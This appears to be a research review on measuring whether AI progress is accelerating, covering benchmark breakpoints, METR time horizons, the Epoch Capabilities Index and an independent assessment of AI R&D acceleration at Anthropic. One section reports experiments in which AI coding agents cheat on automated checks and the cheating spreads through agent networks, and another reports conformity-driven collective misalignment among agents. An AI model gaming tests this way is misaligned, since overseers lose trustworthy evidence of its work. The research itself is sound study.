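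Finally, the signals take a lot of data to measure. The standard error of an autocorrelation φ estimated from n observations is about √((1 − φ²)/n). If r falls from 1 to 0.2, an analyst needs about 23 observations before the change and 23 after it for an even chance of detecting the rise in autocorrelation at 95 per cent confidence. If r falls only from 1 to 0.8, that increases to about 960 observations (80 years of monthly data) on each side. Detecting the rise in variance takes fewer, about 435 on each side, but stronger shocks can also raise variance, even if recovery hasn't slowed.

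Climate researchers face the same limits. *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, a study of a system of ocean currents, calculates that when 50 years of data are just enough to detect a rise in variance, detecting a rise in autocorrelation takes about 75 years of data. Closer to the tipping point, the average time until the currents collapse by chance becomes shorter than the 50-year window.

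### Machine-learned warnings

*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) tested both the classic signals and a machine-learning model on plankton records from nine lakes. Many of the records contained abrupt shifts, but the researchers classified only four as critical transitions, the kind of shift that slowing down should precede.

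Most signals predicted the transitions no better than chance, even with the data processing that made each method most accurate. The best approach combined several plankton series and added new data as they arrived. It was right 59 per cent of the time on monthly data and 71 per cent on yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50 per cent.

The machine-learning model, EWSNet, was correct about 41 per cent of the time. With unscaled monthly data, it recognised 92 per cent of the series that were heading for a transition but only 20 per cent of those that weren't. With scaled data, it recognised 12 per cent and 77 per cent respectively. The study had 44 series with a transition ahead and 242 without. At the unscaled rates, 17 per cent of alarms in this collection would be real, barely more than the 15 per cent expected from picking series at random.

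*Machine learning methods trained on simple models can predict critical transitions* makes the optimistic case for machine learning. EWSNet's developers recommend retraining it for each kind of system, which O'Brien and colleagues deliberately did not do. Du Plessis and colleagues also report that machine learning models can give earlier warnings than the classic signals but remain prone to false alarms on cases unlike their training data. Newer models, such as those in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026), learn from examples supplied at the time of use and may generalise better. But nobody has a collection of past AI risk transitions on which to train or check a model.

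### Which AI series could show slowing down

Most AI indicators don't meet the conditions because they keep growing and have no usual level to return to. Growth can also look like the warning signal. If monthly incident reports follow a Poisson process and rise from 10 to 50, their variance rises fivefold, as it would if r fell from 1 to 0.2. An analyst could study departures from the trend instead, but a slow return to the trend in benchmark scores may only mean that several models in a row share a base model.

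A rate that stays roughly level under heavy use would be more suitable. One example is the hourly share of AI agents' actions that a company's monitoring system flags. Hourly readings would give 960 observations in 40 days, although the analyst would first have to remove daily and weekly cycles.

Groups of AI agents that influence one another fit the theory better still. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, put 50 copies of a language model in a group, showed one copy at a time what the others supported, and asked it to choose between two opinions. The probability that it chose the first was

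P = ½{1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}

where m is the first opinion's lead (from −1 to 1), β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. If conformity is strong and bias is weak, the group has two stable states, and it can get stuck on an opinion that it would not reach from an even start. In one case, 35 added agents that never changed their minds flipped the group's opinion, and it stayed flipped after they left.

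The flip is a fold bifurcation, so recovery from small disturbances should slow before it. The equation implies a recovery rate of 1 − β(1 − m²) per round of updates, where m is the majority's lead. If β is 1.5 and the lead is 0.9, the rate is 0.72. As the bias turns against the majority and the lead shrinks to 0.7, the rate drops to 0.24, and it reaches zero at a lead of 0.58. But anyone who can measure β and the bias h can calculate the tipping point directly, as De Marzo and colleagues did, without waiting for a warning.

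*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found signs of tipping points in a simulated community of 25 agents that work, communicate and compete for resources. When the researchers steered every agent away from benevolence, the population quickly collapsed. When they varied the share of agents steered this way, the average population changed abruptly at around a quarter. This threshold is approximate because they tested shares only in steps of 25 percentage points. A community in which that share rose gradually would be a natural place to look for slowing down.

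### The spread of cheating among agents

Contagion among agents more closely matches the epidemic version of the theory. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examines agents that cheat on a programming task to pass an automated check. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the final share was 12 per cent. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest.

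Some agents cheated without copying others. The planted cheater's six neighbours made up at most 3 per cent of the 191 agents in each network that were free to choose, so that one cheater can't explain a cheating rate of 11 per cent in the first round. In a separate experiment, Vaid found that 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, and none did when they saw no earlier work. Cheating in the networks stopped when they moved on to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules.

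Another of the experiments gives a rough estimate of R, the average number of agents each cheater leads to cheat. Agents saw the work of six teammates, one of whom had cheated. With no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated, compared with 12 of 80 after one warning and 2 of 80 after two. If six agents see each cheater's work, R is at most about 4.6 without a warning, 0.9 with one and 0.15 with two. These are upper limits because some agents would have cheated anyway and the groups who see each cheater's work overlap. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar factor, such that cheating dies out when it is below 1 and spreads when it is above 1.

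By this estimate, a single short message could take a network from well above the epidemic threshold to just below it. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah et al., 2026) likewise found that a brief warning made agents almost immune to ideas designed to spread from agent to agent. Risk can rise just as suddenly. When Vaid told agents working alone that the system accepted any code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who weren't told this. The choice of model matters as much, since none of the 84 agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 copied an accepted cheat.

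Slowing down gives a warning only if R approaches 1 gradually. A company that changes its agents' instructions or switches models overnight could push R past 1 all at once. Cluster sizes would be more useful for gradual changes, such as agents sharing a little more of their work each month. The company could also plant harmless test cases before each update and count how many agents copy them, which would measure R directly.

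### Growth that feeds on itself

For series that grow, a more direct test is whether the growth rate rises with the level. A simple model is

dy/dt = a × y^(1+b)

If b is zero, growth is exponential and the doubling time is constant. If b is above zero, growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes less time than the last. With b = 0.5 and a first doubling of 12 months, the next two take 8.5 and 6 months, and the model reaches infinity after 41 months. Real growth must stop before then, but the doubling time keeps shrinking until it does. Analysts have fitted such curves to AI benchmarks.

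Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looks for self-feeding growth in the American economy and defines a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 per cent a year. Whether growth accelerates depends on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, labour and other slow-growing inputs become a bottleneck. If it is above 1, information technology takes over a growing share of production, and growth accelerates because the technology also helps to produce more of itself. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and technology that improves by 10 per cent a year, growth explodes after about 70 years.

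Nordhaus derived six tests from this model:

| What a coming singularity implies | What the US data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | About 1 | Ambiguous |
| Rising productivity growth | A peak in the 1950s, and only 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Rising share of income going to capital | Up by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive |
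| Capital growing ever faster than output | A slow fall in capital relative to output since 1960 | Negative |
| Rising share of information technology in capital | A rise overall, but a recent fall for computers | Positive |
| Faster productivity growth outside the technology industry | No broad increase | Negative |

The last test checks whether a boom is missing from official statistics because of poor measurement. If the statistics understated improvements in computers, the gains should still appear as higher productivity in the industries that use them. This test was negative, and so was a separate test of consumer spending. Goods whose prices fell fastest took a slightly smaller share of spending, which slowed overall growth by about 0.1 per cent a year.

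For the two positive tests, Nordhaus extended the recent trends and got dates of around 2100 or later. These dates deserve little weight because they assume that the shares keep rising at their recent pace, although in the model growth speeds up as capital's share rises. It is also unclear whether technology caused the rise in capital's share, since some economists attribute much of it to housing or measurement error.

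The negative results are stronger evidence, but only about the period they cover. The data in the 2017 version end by 2015, before today's language models. Nordhaus published the final version in 2021. National statistics would also be slow to show a loop that starts in one small industry. If annual growth in an industry that made up 1 per cent of the economy rose from 20 to 40 per cent, total growth would rise by only 0.2 percentage points.

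An analyst could instead test for the feedback loop in research, where it would start. Nordhaus describes an older family of models in which research produces knowledge, and knowledge raises the output available for more research. With a constant workforce, growth explodes if doubling the resources for research more than doubles the pace of discovery. Economists had not taken this possibility seriously, partly because productivity growth wasn't rising and partly because the models ignored diminishing returns. When AI speeds up AI research, the central uncertainty is also whether returns diminish quickly enough to prevent an explosion.

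## Capability benchmarks and whether their slope has changed

If AI has begun to speed up AI research, the effect should appear in new models' benchmark scores long before it appears in national statistics. Several groups have looked for a change in the slope of those scores, and most found that progress sped up in 2024. Their estimates of the speedup range from 1.4-fold to threefold, and the evidence comes mainly from programming and mathematics.

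### Why a single benchmark misleads

A benchmark score can't go below 0 or above 100 per cent, so steady improvement produces an S-shaped curve. In an invented example, a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the log-odds of a correct answer, ln[p/(1 − p)], rise by 1 every four months.

| Month | Score | Gain in four months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8% | – |
| 4 | 4.7% | 2.9 points |
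| 8 | 11.9% | 7.2 points |
| 12 | 26.9% | 15.0 points |
| 16 | 50.0% | 23.1 points |
| 20 | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 24 | 88.1% | 15.0 points |
| 28 | 95.3% | 7.2 points |
| 32 | 98.2% | 2.9 points |

AI improves at a constant pace, but the benchmark gain in each four-month period grows eightfold and then shrinks eightfold. An analyst who saw only the first 16 months would report a dramatic acceleration, and one who saw only the last 16 would report that progress had stalled.

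Plotting log-odds instead of scores straightens the curve, but it also magnifies noise near 0 and 100 per cent. On a test of 100 questions, chance typically moves a score of 50 per cent by the equivalent of 0.8 months of progress, and a score of 98 per cent by about three months. Errors in the answer key also limit how high the log-odds can go. If 3 per cent of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97 per cent, so the log-odds level off at about 3.5 however much models improve.

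Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before they saturate. To follow progress for longer, researchers have to link old benchmarks to new ones.

### How the ECI joins benchmarks

The method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* describes, puts models and benchmarks on one scale. It assumes that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

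C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scores 50 per cent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty.

With this formula, an analyst can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose α is 1 for both an easy and a hard benchmark. An old model scores 50 per cent on the easy benchmark, and a newer model scores 88 per cent, which makes the newer model 2 units more capable. The newer model scores only 27 per cent on the hard benchmark, so that benchmark is 1 unit above it. If the latest model scores 73 per cent on the hard benchmark, it is 1 unit above that benchmark and 4 units above the old model.

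The comparison depends entirely on the model in the middle. If its developer had tuned it to score 95 per cent on the easy benchmark, it would seem 3 units better than the old model instead of 2. The latest model would then seem 5 units better, as if AI had made a sudden jump.

In practice, many models provide the links. The fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores, which cover about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models and 38 benchmarks. It excludes models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The formula doesn't include dates, so it doesn't assume any trend over time.

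The scale has no natural zero or unit. The published ECI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Those models were 0.84 units apart on the paper's original scale, so one original unit is about 24 ECI points.

A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which includes images. The slope of the index could therefore change because its mix of benchmarks changed, or because a company with different strengths took the lead. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Still, the combined score predicts METR's time horizons fairly well, accounting for 85 per cent of the variation in their logarithms, compared with 62 per cent for the median single benchmark.

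### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by timing people. It pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, checks the runs for cheating, and fits the curve

ln[p/(1 − p)] = a − b log₂ t

where p is the agent's chance of success and t is the human time in minutes. The time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half, or 2^(a/b). If a is 6 and b is 1, the horizon is 64 minutes. That agent would complete 73 per cent of 32-minute tasks and 27 per cent of 128-minute tasks. METR also reports an 80 per cent horizon, which would be about 24 minutes for this agent.

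The horizon measures how hard the tasks are, and agents usually finish them several times faster than people do. It also averages over very uneven results. METR reports that on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that across 26 models, repeated runs on a task all ended the same way 83 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs were independent. Repeating a task therefore adds little information, and precision depends mostly on the number of different tasks.

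The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. This would barely change the slope if it applied to all models, but another possible bias would affect it more. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. If they were too short by a factor of 1.5 at eight hours but correct at four minutes, the true rise between those points would be 7.5 doublings instead of 6.9, and the true doubling time would be about 8 per cent shorter than METR's estimate. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

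### The change in 2024

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* applies a breakpoint procedure to real scores and finds a break in April 2024. Frontier capability grew by 0.352 units a year before the break and 0.689 units a year after it. The ratio of these slopes is 1.95, just short of the paper's detection threshold of 2. The same procedure often found accelerations in simulated data that contained none, so this result is weak evidence on its own.

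Epoch AI later found a similar break in the ECI, which grew 90 per cent faster from April 2024. If the earlier pace was about 8 points a year, as the paper's slope implies, the later pace was about 15. Epoch AI also found that METR's time horizons grew 40 per cent faster from October 2024.

Other estimates of the acceleration in time horizons are higher. METR's original paper suggested that the doubling time had dropped from seven months to four, a ratio of 1.75. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, a ratio of about 2.1 on a logarithmic scale.

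| Series | Change | Estimated date | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 0.352 to 0.689 units a year | April 2024 | 1.95 |
| ECI, Epoch AI | About 8 to 15 points a year | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| Time horizon, Epoch AI | Up 40 per cent | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| Time horizon, METR's original paper | Doubling in 7 months, then 4 | 2024 | 1.75 |
| Time horizon, *METR Time Horizons* | Threefold to tenfold a year | 2024 | 2.1 |

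These five findings aren't independent, because the first two use largely the same benchmarks, the last three use METR's tasks, and all five follow many of the same models.

The pace before the break is also poorly known. In Epoch AI's table of ECI scores, GPT-4 scored 125.8 in March 2023, and only one model beat it in the following 12 months, by less than a point. By November 2025 the highest score was 154.0. Because the highest score rose early on in a few large steps with long gaps between them, the estimated slope depends heavily on the starting date. GPT-4's score also has an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than the progress expected in two years at 8 points a year.

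The slope of METR's trend has also changed with its tasks. In the revised set released in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. These changes shortened the doubling time for the period since 2023 from 165 days to 131, which raises annual growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold.

The new estimate lies just inside the old confidence interval, which ran from 129 to 211 days. But that interval shows how much the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, and 155 of the 228 tasks in the new set were also in the old one. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two sets measure slightly different trends.

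On the new set, the doubling time is 196 days measured from 2019, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. These figures are weaker evidence of acceleration than they appear. The longest trend relies on old estimates for models from before 2023, and the shortest uses only a few models. The shortest trend also starts where the chart seems to bend, which amounts to searching informally for a break.

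### Eight curves and four metrics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a better test, which measured how well curves predicted scores that had not been used to fit them. It covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each metric. Three were a straight line, a line with at most one bend, and a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. (Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, work through a problem in many intermediate steps before they answer.) The other five steepen over time and range from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

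The researchers fitted each curve to a short early record, such as the ECI up to June 2024, and used it to predict all the later scores. They then added the next observation to the record, refitted the curve and repeated the process. They ranked the curves by their average error over the following six months, a period they had chosen in advance. They also checked whether the same curve still ranked first when they left out a single observation or a tenth of the record.

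Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit the data best across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level, and their scores then rose about two to three times as fast as those of other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line fit best.

Epoch AI offers two explanations for the exception. The first is that WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies haven't focused their recent training on such conditions. The acceleration would then be limited to certain skills. The second is that WeirdML has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so a break would be hard to detect. In that case, the acceleration may be general but not visible in this index. The contest can't show which explanation is right.

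The three metrics that did accelerate all lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Checkable answers suit reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and companies used much more of it from 2024. The mathematics index also shares some benchmarks with the ECI.

The comparison of eight curves doesn't show how much of the change was a jump and how much was a lasting rise in the growth rate. The curve that predicted best allows both. None of the eight allows a jump with no change in slope, so the researchers didn't test whether a jump alone would predict the scores as well. The steeper slope among reasoning models suggests that it would not, but the two-to-threefold figure has no confidence interval.

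The split between reasoning and other models also benefits from hindsight. Nobody could have made that split in January or June 2024, when the earliest training records for the time horizon and the ECI end. Several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual metrics. Two straight lines imply that progress continues at its new, faster pace, while a hyperbola implies that it keeps accelerating without limit. The contest is good evidence that progress sped up, but it provides little evidence about whether progress will speed up again.

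### Record scores and frequent releases

Most of these trends include only models that set a record when they came out. This keeps weak models from lowering the trend, but it also favours models that scored well partly by luck. As companies release more models, luck is likely to raise the best score by a larger amount.

If noise typically moves ECI scores by 2 points, the highest score among four equally capable models will be about 2 points too high on average, and the highest among 16 about 3.5 points too high. A fourfold increase in releases therefore produces a one-time rise of about 1.5 points in the record score.

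Frequent releases also reveal progress sooner. If record models appear every two months instead of every six, the average age of the current record falls from three months to one. When scores rise by 15 points a year, this raises the current record by an average of 2.5 points, again only once.

Luck and faster releases together add about 4 points. The ECI record rose by 27 points in the 21 months before November 2025, whereas the old pace of 8 points a year would have produced about 14. The two effects could therefore explain perhaps a third of the excess of about 13 points.

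Frequent releases can also distort the fit, because a period with many new models contributes more data points. In Epoch AI's table, models set new records on 11 dates between April 2024 and November 2025. Epoch AI therefore repeated its analysis with the data prepared in four ways. One version used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. Another drew a straight line between successive records and gave every day equal weight. The main conclusions were the same each time.

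### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published new measurements of public models' skills relevant to AI research. METR needed new tasks because the best models could already complete most of the old ones. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, as well as open-ended tasks that require judgement.

AI capabilities continued to grow rapidly on tasks with a checkable answer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

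A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, falls between METR's January estimates of 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024, so it gives no sign that growth in the time horizon sped up again during 2026. Comparing individual models gives no sign of a speedup either. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of 5.3 hours. Growth from there to 40 hours in a year is one doubling about every four months, although the two figures come from different sets of tasks.

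A comparison over a shorter period is almost useless because the estimates are so uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, and growth from 12 to 40 hours by November would mean one doubling every five to six months. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the time horizon could have doubled every three months over that period or not grown at all.

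Models did much worse on the tasks that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did.

These results show a large gap in current ability, but they can't reveal a trend. A score of zero lies on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a model that is nearly good enough scores the same as one that is nowhere near, so several years of zeros would be compatible with rapid improvement.

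Longer tasks also take more expert time to calibrate. Having four experts attempt each of 30 one-hour tasks would take 120 hours. If each task took 40 hours, it would take 4,800 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. In the January set, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Open-ended tasks also need expert graders, who may disagree with one another.

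The time horizon is least reliable for the most capable models, where it matters most. When a model completes nearly every task in the set, METR has few failures from which to estimate the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The upper end of the interval around that estimate then depends mainly on the shape of the fitted curve, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

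### The missing unit of capability

Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, arguing that claims about the speed of AI progress, including whether it is accelerating, need an interval scale. On such a scale, one more unit always means the same amount of improvement. Celsius is an interval scale for temperature, but benchmark scores, time horizons and combined indices are not interval scales for capability, because a small increase in score can reflect a large increase in capability, or the reverse.

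If scores show only which of two models is better, an analyst can stretch or squeeze the scale without contradicting the data. This can turn a straight line into a curve, so "accelerating" has no fixed meaning on such a scale. Lewis is right that no index definitively measures how fast intelligence in general is growing.

The objection is weaker against narrower claims. Suppose a safety rule applies when a model can complete half of all week-long software tasks. Stretching the scale doesn't change when that happens, and a forecast of the date can be right or wrong. The slope of a particular index is useful if it helps to predict such dates, and Epoch AI's contest tested whether it does.

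An analyst can also check whether a bend comes from the scale. If the ECI stretched above some level, every group of developers would seem to speed up on reaching it, whenever that happened. The frontier was at about 127 points when it bent in April 2024, and the best Chinese model in Epoch AI's table passed that level a few months later. The best Chinese score was 112 in September 2023, 129 in September 2024 and 145 in September 2025, a gain of 17 points in the first year and 16 in the second. A stretched scale should have made the second gain larger. The check is rough, because Chinese developers were catching up during the first year and the score of 112 has an interval from 93 to 117, but it does not support the idea that the scale caused the bend.

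Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks in the 2 to 30 minute range are about equally hard for AI, so a small gain in ability there can produce a large gain in time horizon. METR puts GPT-4's horizon at about 3.5 minutes in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at 60 minutes in February 2025. Frontier models thus moved through this range during the same period when their horizons seemed to speed up, and the scale may account for some of that apparent acceleration.

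However, the same study suggests that this didn't cause the acceleration on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability from all the tasks it attempted, without converting that ability into human time. After a simple rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, so it smooths over the flat stretch. The published figures for models with horizons between about 2 and 15 minutes are less accurate as time horizons, but they track ability well.

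Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that METR's series grew exponentially, but they warn that difficulty may not keep rising with length at the same rate for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the set they analysed stops. If week-long and month-long tasks were equally hard for AI, the time horizon could quadruple with little real improvement.

### The predicted plateau

Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that progress might soon level off. They fitted a single S-curve to capability, then also split capability into two parts, the base model and its ability to reason, and gave each its own S-curve. They dated the turning point for base models to November 2024 and projected that reasoning would reach its own in June 2026. Their forecast stayed close to METR's exponential trend until about July 2026 and then flattened.

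By November, the predicted plateau had not appeared. The best models were completing tasks of about 40 hours, far above the ceiling of a few hours that the single S-curve implied. This also exceeded the old exponential trend, which Cotra estimated would reach just under 20 hours at the end of 2026.

The failure shows why a close fit to past data is a poor guide to future results. The single S-curve had a root-mean-square error of about 5 minutes on the 15 horizons in its data, compared with about 18 minutes for METR's exponential. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair because the two fits measured error on different scales, and that later data would be needed to choose between the curves.

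Their broader argument still holds. They suggest that a series of technologies can keep growth going, each taking over as the last levels off. The simplest version, which multiplies several S-curves together, can't explain a speed-up in 2024. The growth rate of every S-curve falls from the start, so on a logarithmic scale their product can only slow down. The version they fitted can explain the speed-up because it adds reasoning as a new ability that earlier models lacked.

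But a theory of this kind is hard to use for forecasting. Its supporters can credit a new technology if growth continues and say that none arrived if growth stops, and no one can tell from the data in advance which will happen.

*METR Time Horizons* made a more specific prediction, that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power. While that share was small, companies could increase spending on reinforcement learning much faster than their total budgets, which they can't do indefinitely. The November doubling time of 3.6 months still means about tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared by then, though the predicted period has another year left.

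A second acceleration may have begun within Anthropic. METR estimated that progress on the company's own index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026).

### Benchmarks and real work

Even if the slope on benchmarks is measured correctly, progress on real work may have a different slope. METR notes that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people it times also know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day. AI agents did substantially worse when METR's researchers judged the overall quality of the work instead of relying on automatic tests.

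*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published on their own use of AI. Naam converted each model's ECI score into a time horizon at 80 per cent success. The estimated horizon was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

A gap of this size doesn't by itself show that the slope is wrong. If real work trailed the benchmark by a constant factor of 33, both would have the same doubling time, and real work would be about 18 months behind at the November pace. The more serious claim is that the gap is widening. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

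Four months is too short to establish a different trend, and the comparison uses horizons converted from ECI scores rather than measured directly. But the comparison agrees with METR's results on judgement and with the steady pace of progress on WeirdML. All three suggest that the acceleration has been strongest on work that companies can check automatically and therefore train for.

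## Measuring acceleration inside one AI company

The acceleration of 2024 appeared across the industry. Evidence of a later acceleration comes mostly from Anthropic, which scores its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI. The AECI also draws on private benchmarks and covers unreleased Anthropic models. In April 2026, Anthropic used it to report a possible speed-up. That autumn, METR spent 11 weeks examining the company's data to find out whether progress had sped up and how much of the change AI had caused.

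### The signal from Mythos Preview

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026. The company didn't make the model generally available, largely because of its ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, published on 7 April, included a check on the pace of progress. Anthropic divided the slope of its models' AECI scores after a chosen breakpoint by the slope before it, so a ratio of 2 means the pace doubled. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint and the data.

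A single model well above the trend at the end of a record can easily produce a range this wide. Suppose an index has risen by 15 points a year, with a new model every two months, and every model has been on the trend except the latest, which is 6 points above it. The table shows the result of fitting two joined lines to this record when the old trend is known.

| Breakpoint | Models after it | Slope ratio |
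|---|---|---|
| 2 months before the latest model | 1 | 3.4 |
| 4 months before | 2 | 2.0 |
| 6 months before | 3 | 1.5 |
| 8 months before | 4 | 1.3 |

The scores are the same in every row, so they can't show which date is right. The result also depends on the choice of benchmarks. When a model gets nearly everything right on most tests, its index score depends on the few that are still hard. Adding or dropping one of those can move the last point, which largely determines the new slope.

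Anthropic accepted that Mythos Preview was above the earlier trend, but attributed the gains to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded, "with less confidence than for any prior model", that AI had not compressed two years of progress into one. Most of the speed-up range of 1.86 to 4.3 is above 2, so the conclusion depended more on Anthropic's explanation of the speed-up than on its size.

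### Later models

Claude Opus 4.7, released soon afterwards, fell back close to the old trend, which suggested that Mythos Preview was a one-off. But Mythos was a new and larger family of models, so the gap between the two reflected size as well as the pace of progress.

Later estimates were below the top of April's range but well above 1. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from a card for one of Anthropic's small Haiku models.

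Anthropic expressed less certainty in private than in public about the speed-up from AI. In August, its public risk report described the speed-up as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. "About 2" would have been a more informative public statement than "less than 2", because the estimate was far too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03.

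### METR's estimate

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing figures and employee surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. It did not ask to test the unreleased models itself, but it learned when each one became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which gave those models a date comparable to a public launch.

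METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models only | 1.9 (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Judgement of most of METR's team, on all the evidence | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

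*dprkay's Shortform* (LessWrong, 2026) puts the recent slope on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier slope of about 15.

The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models. The wider range, from 1.1 to 2.9, comes from changing an assumption about how difficulty is distributed across tasks. If the hardest tasks are closer together in difficulty than the index assumes, a model that moves from one to the next has improved less than its score implies. METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well, so the data can't show which is right. The problem is worst for the newest models because Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated.

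Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4 for all developers. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the Anthropic-only figure of 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case 1.9 may be the better guide.

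METR also judged that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the redactions removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own but acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check.

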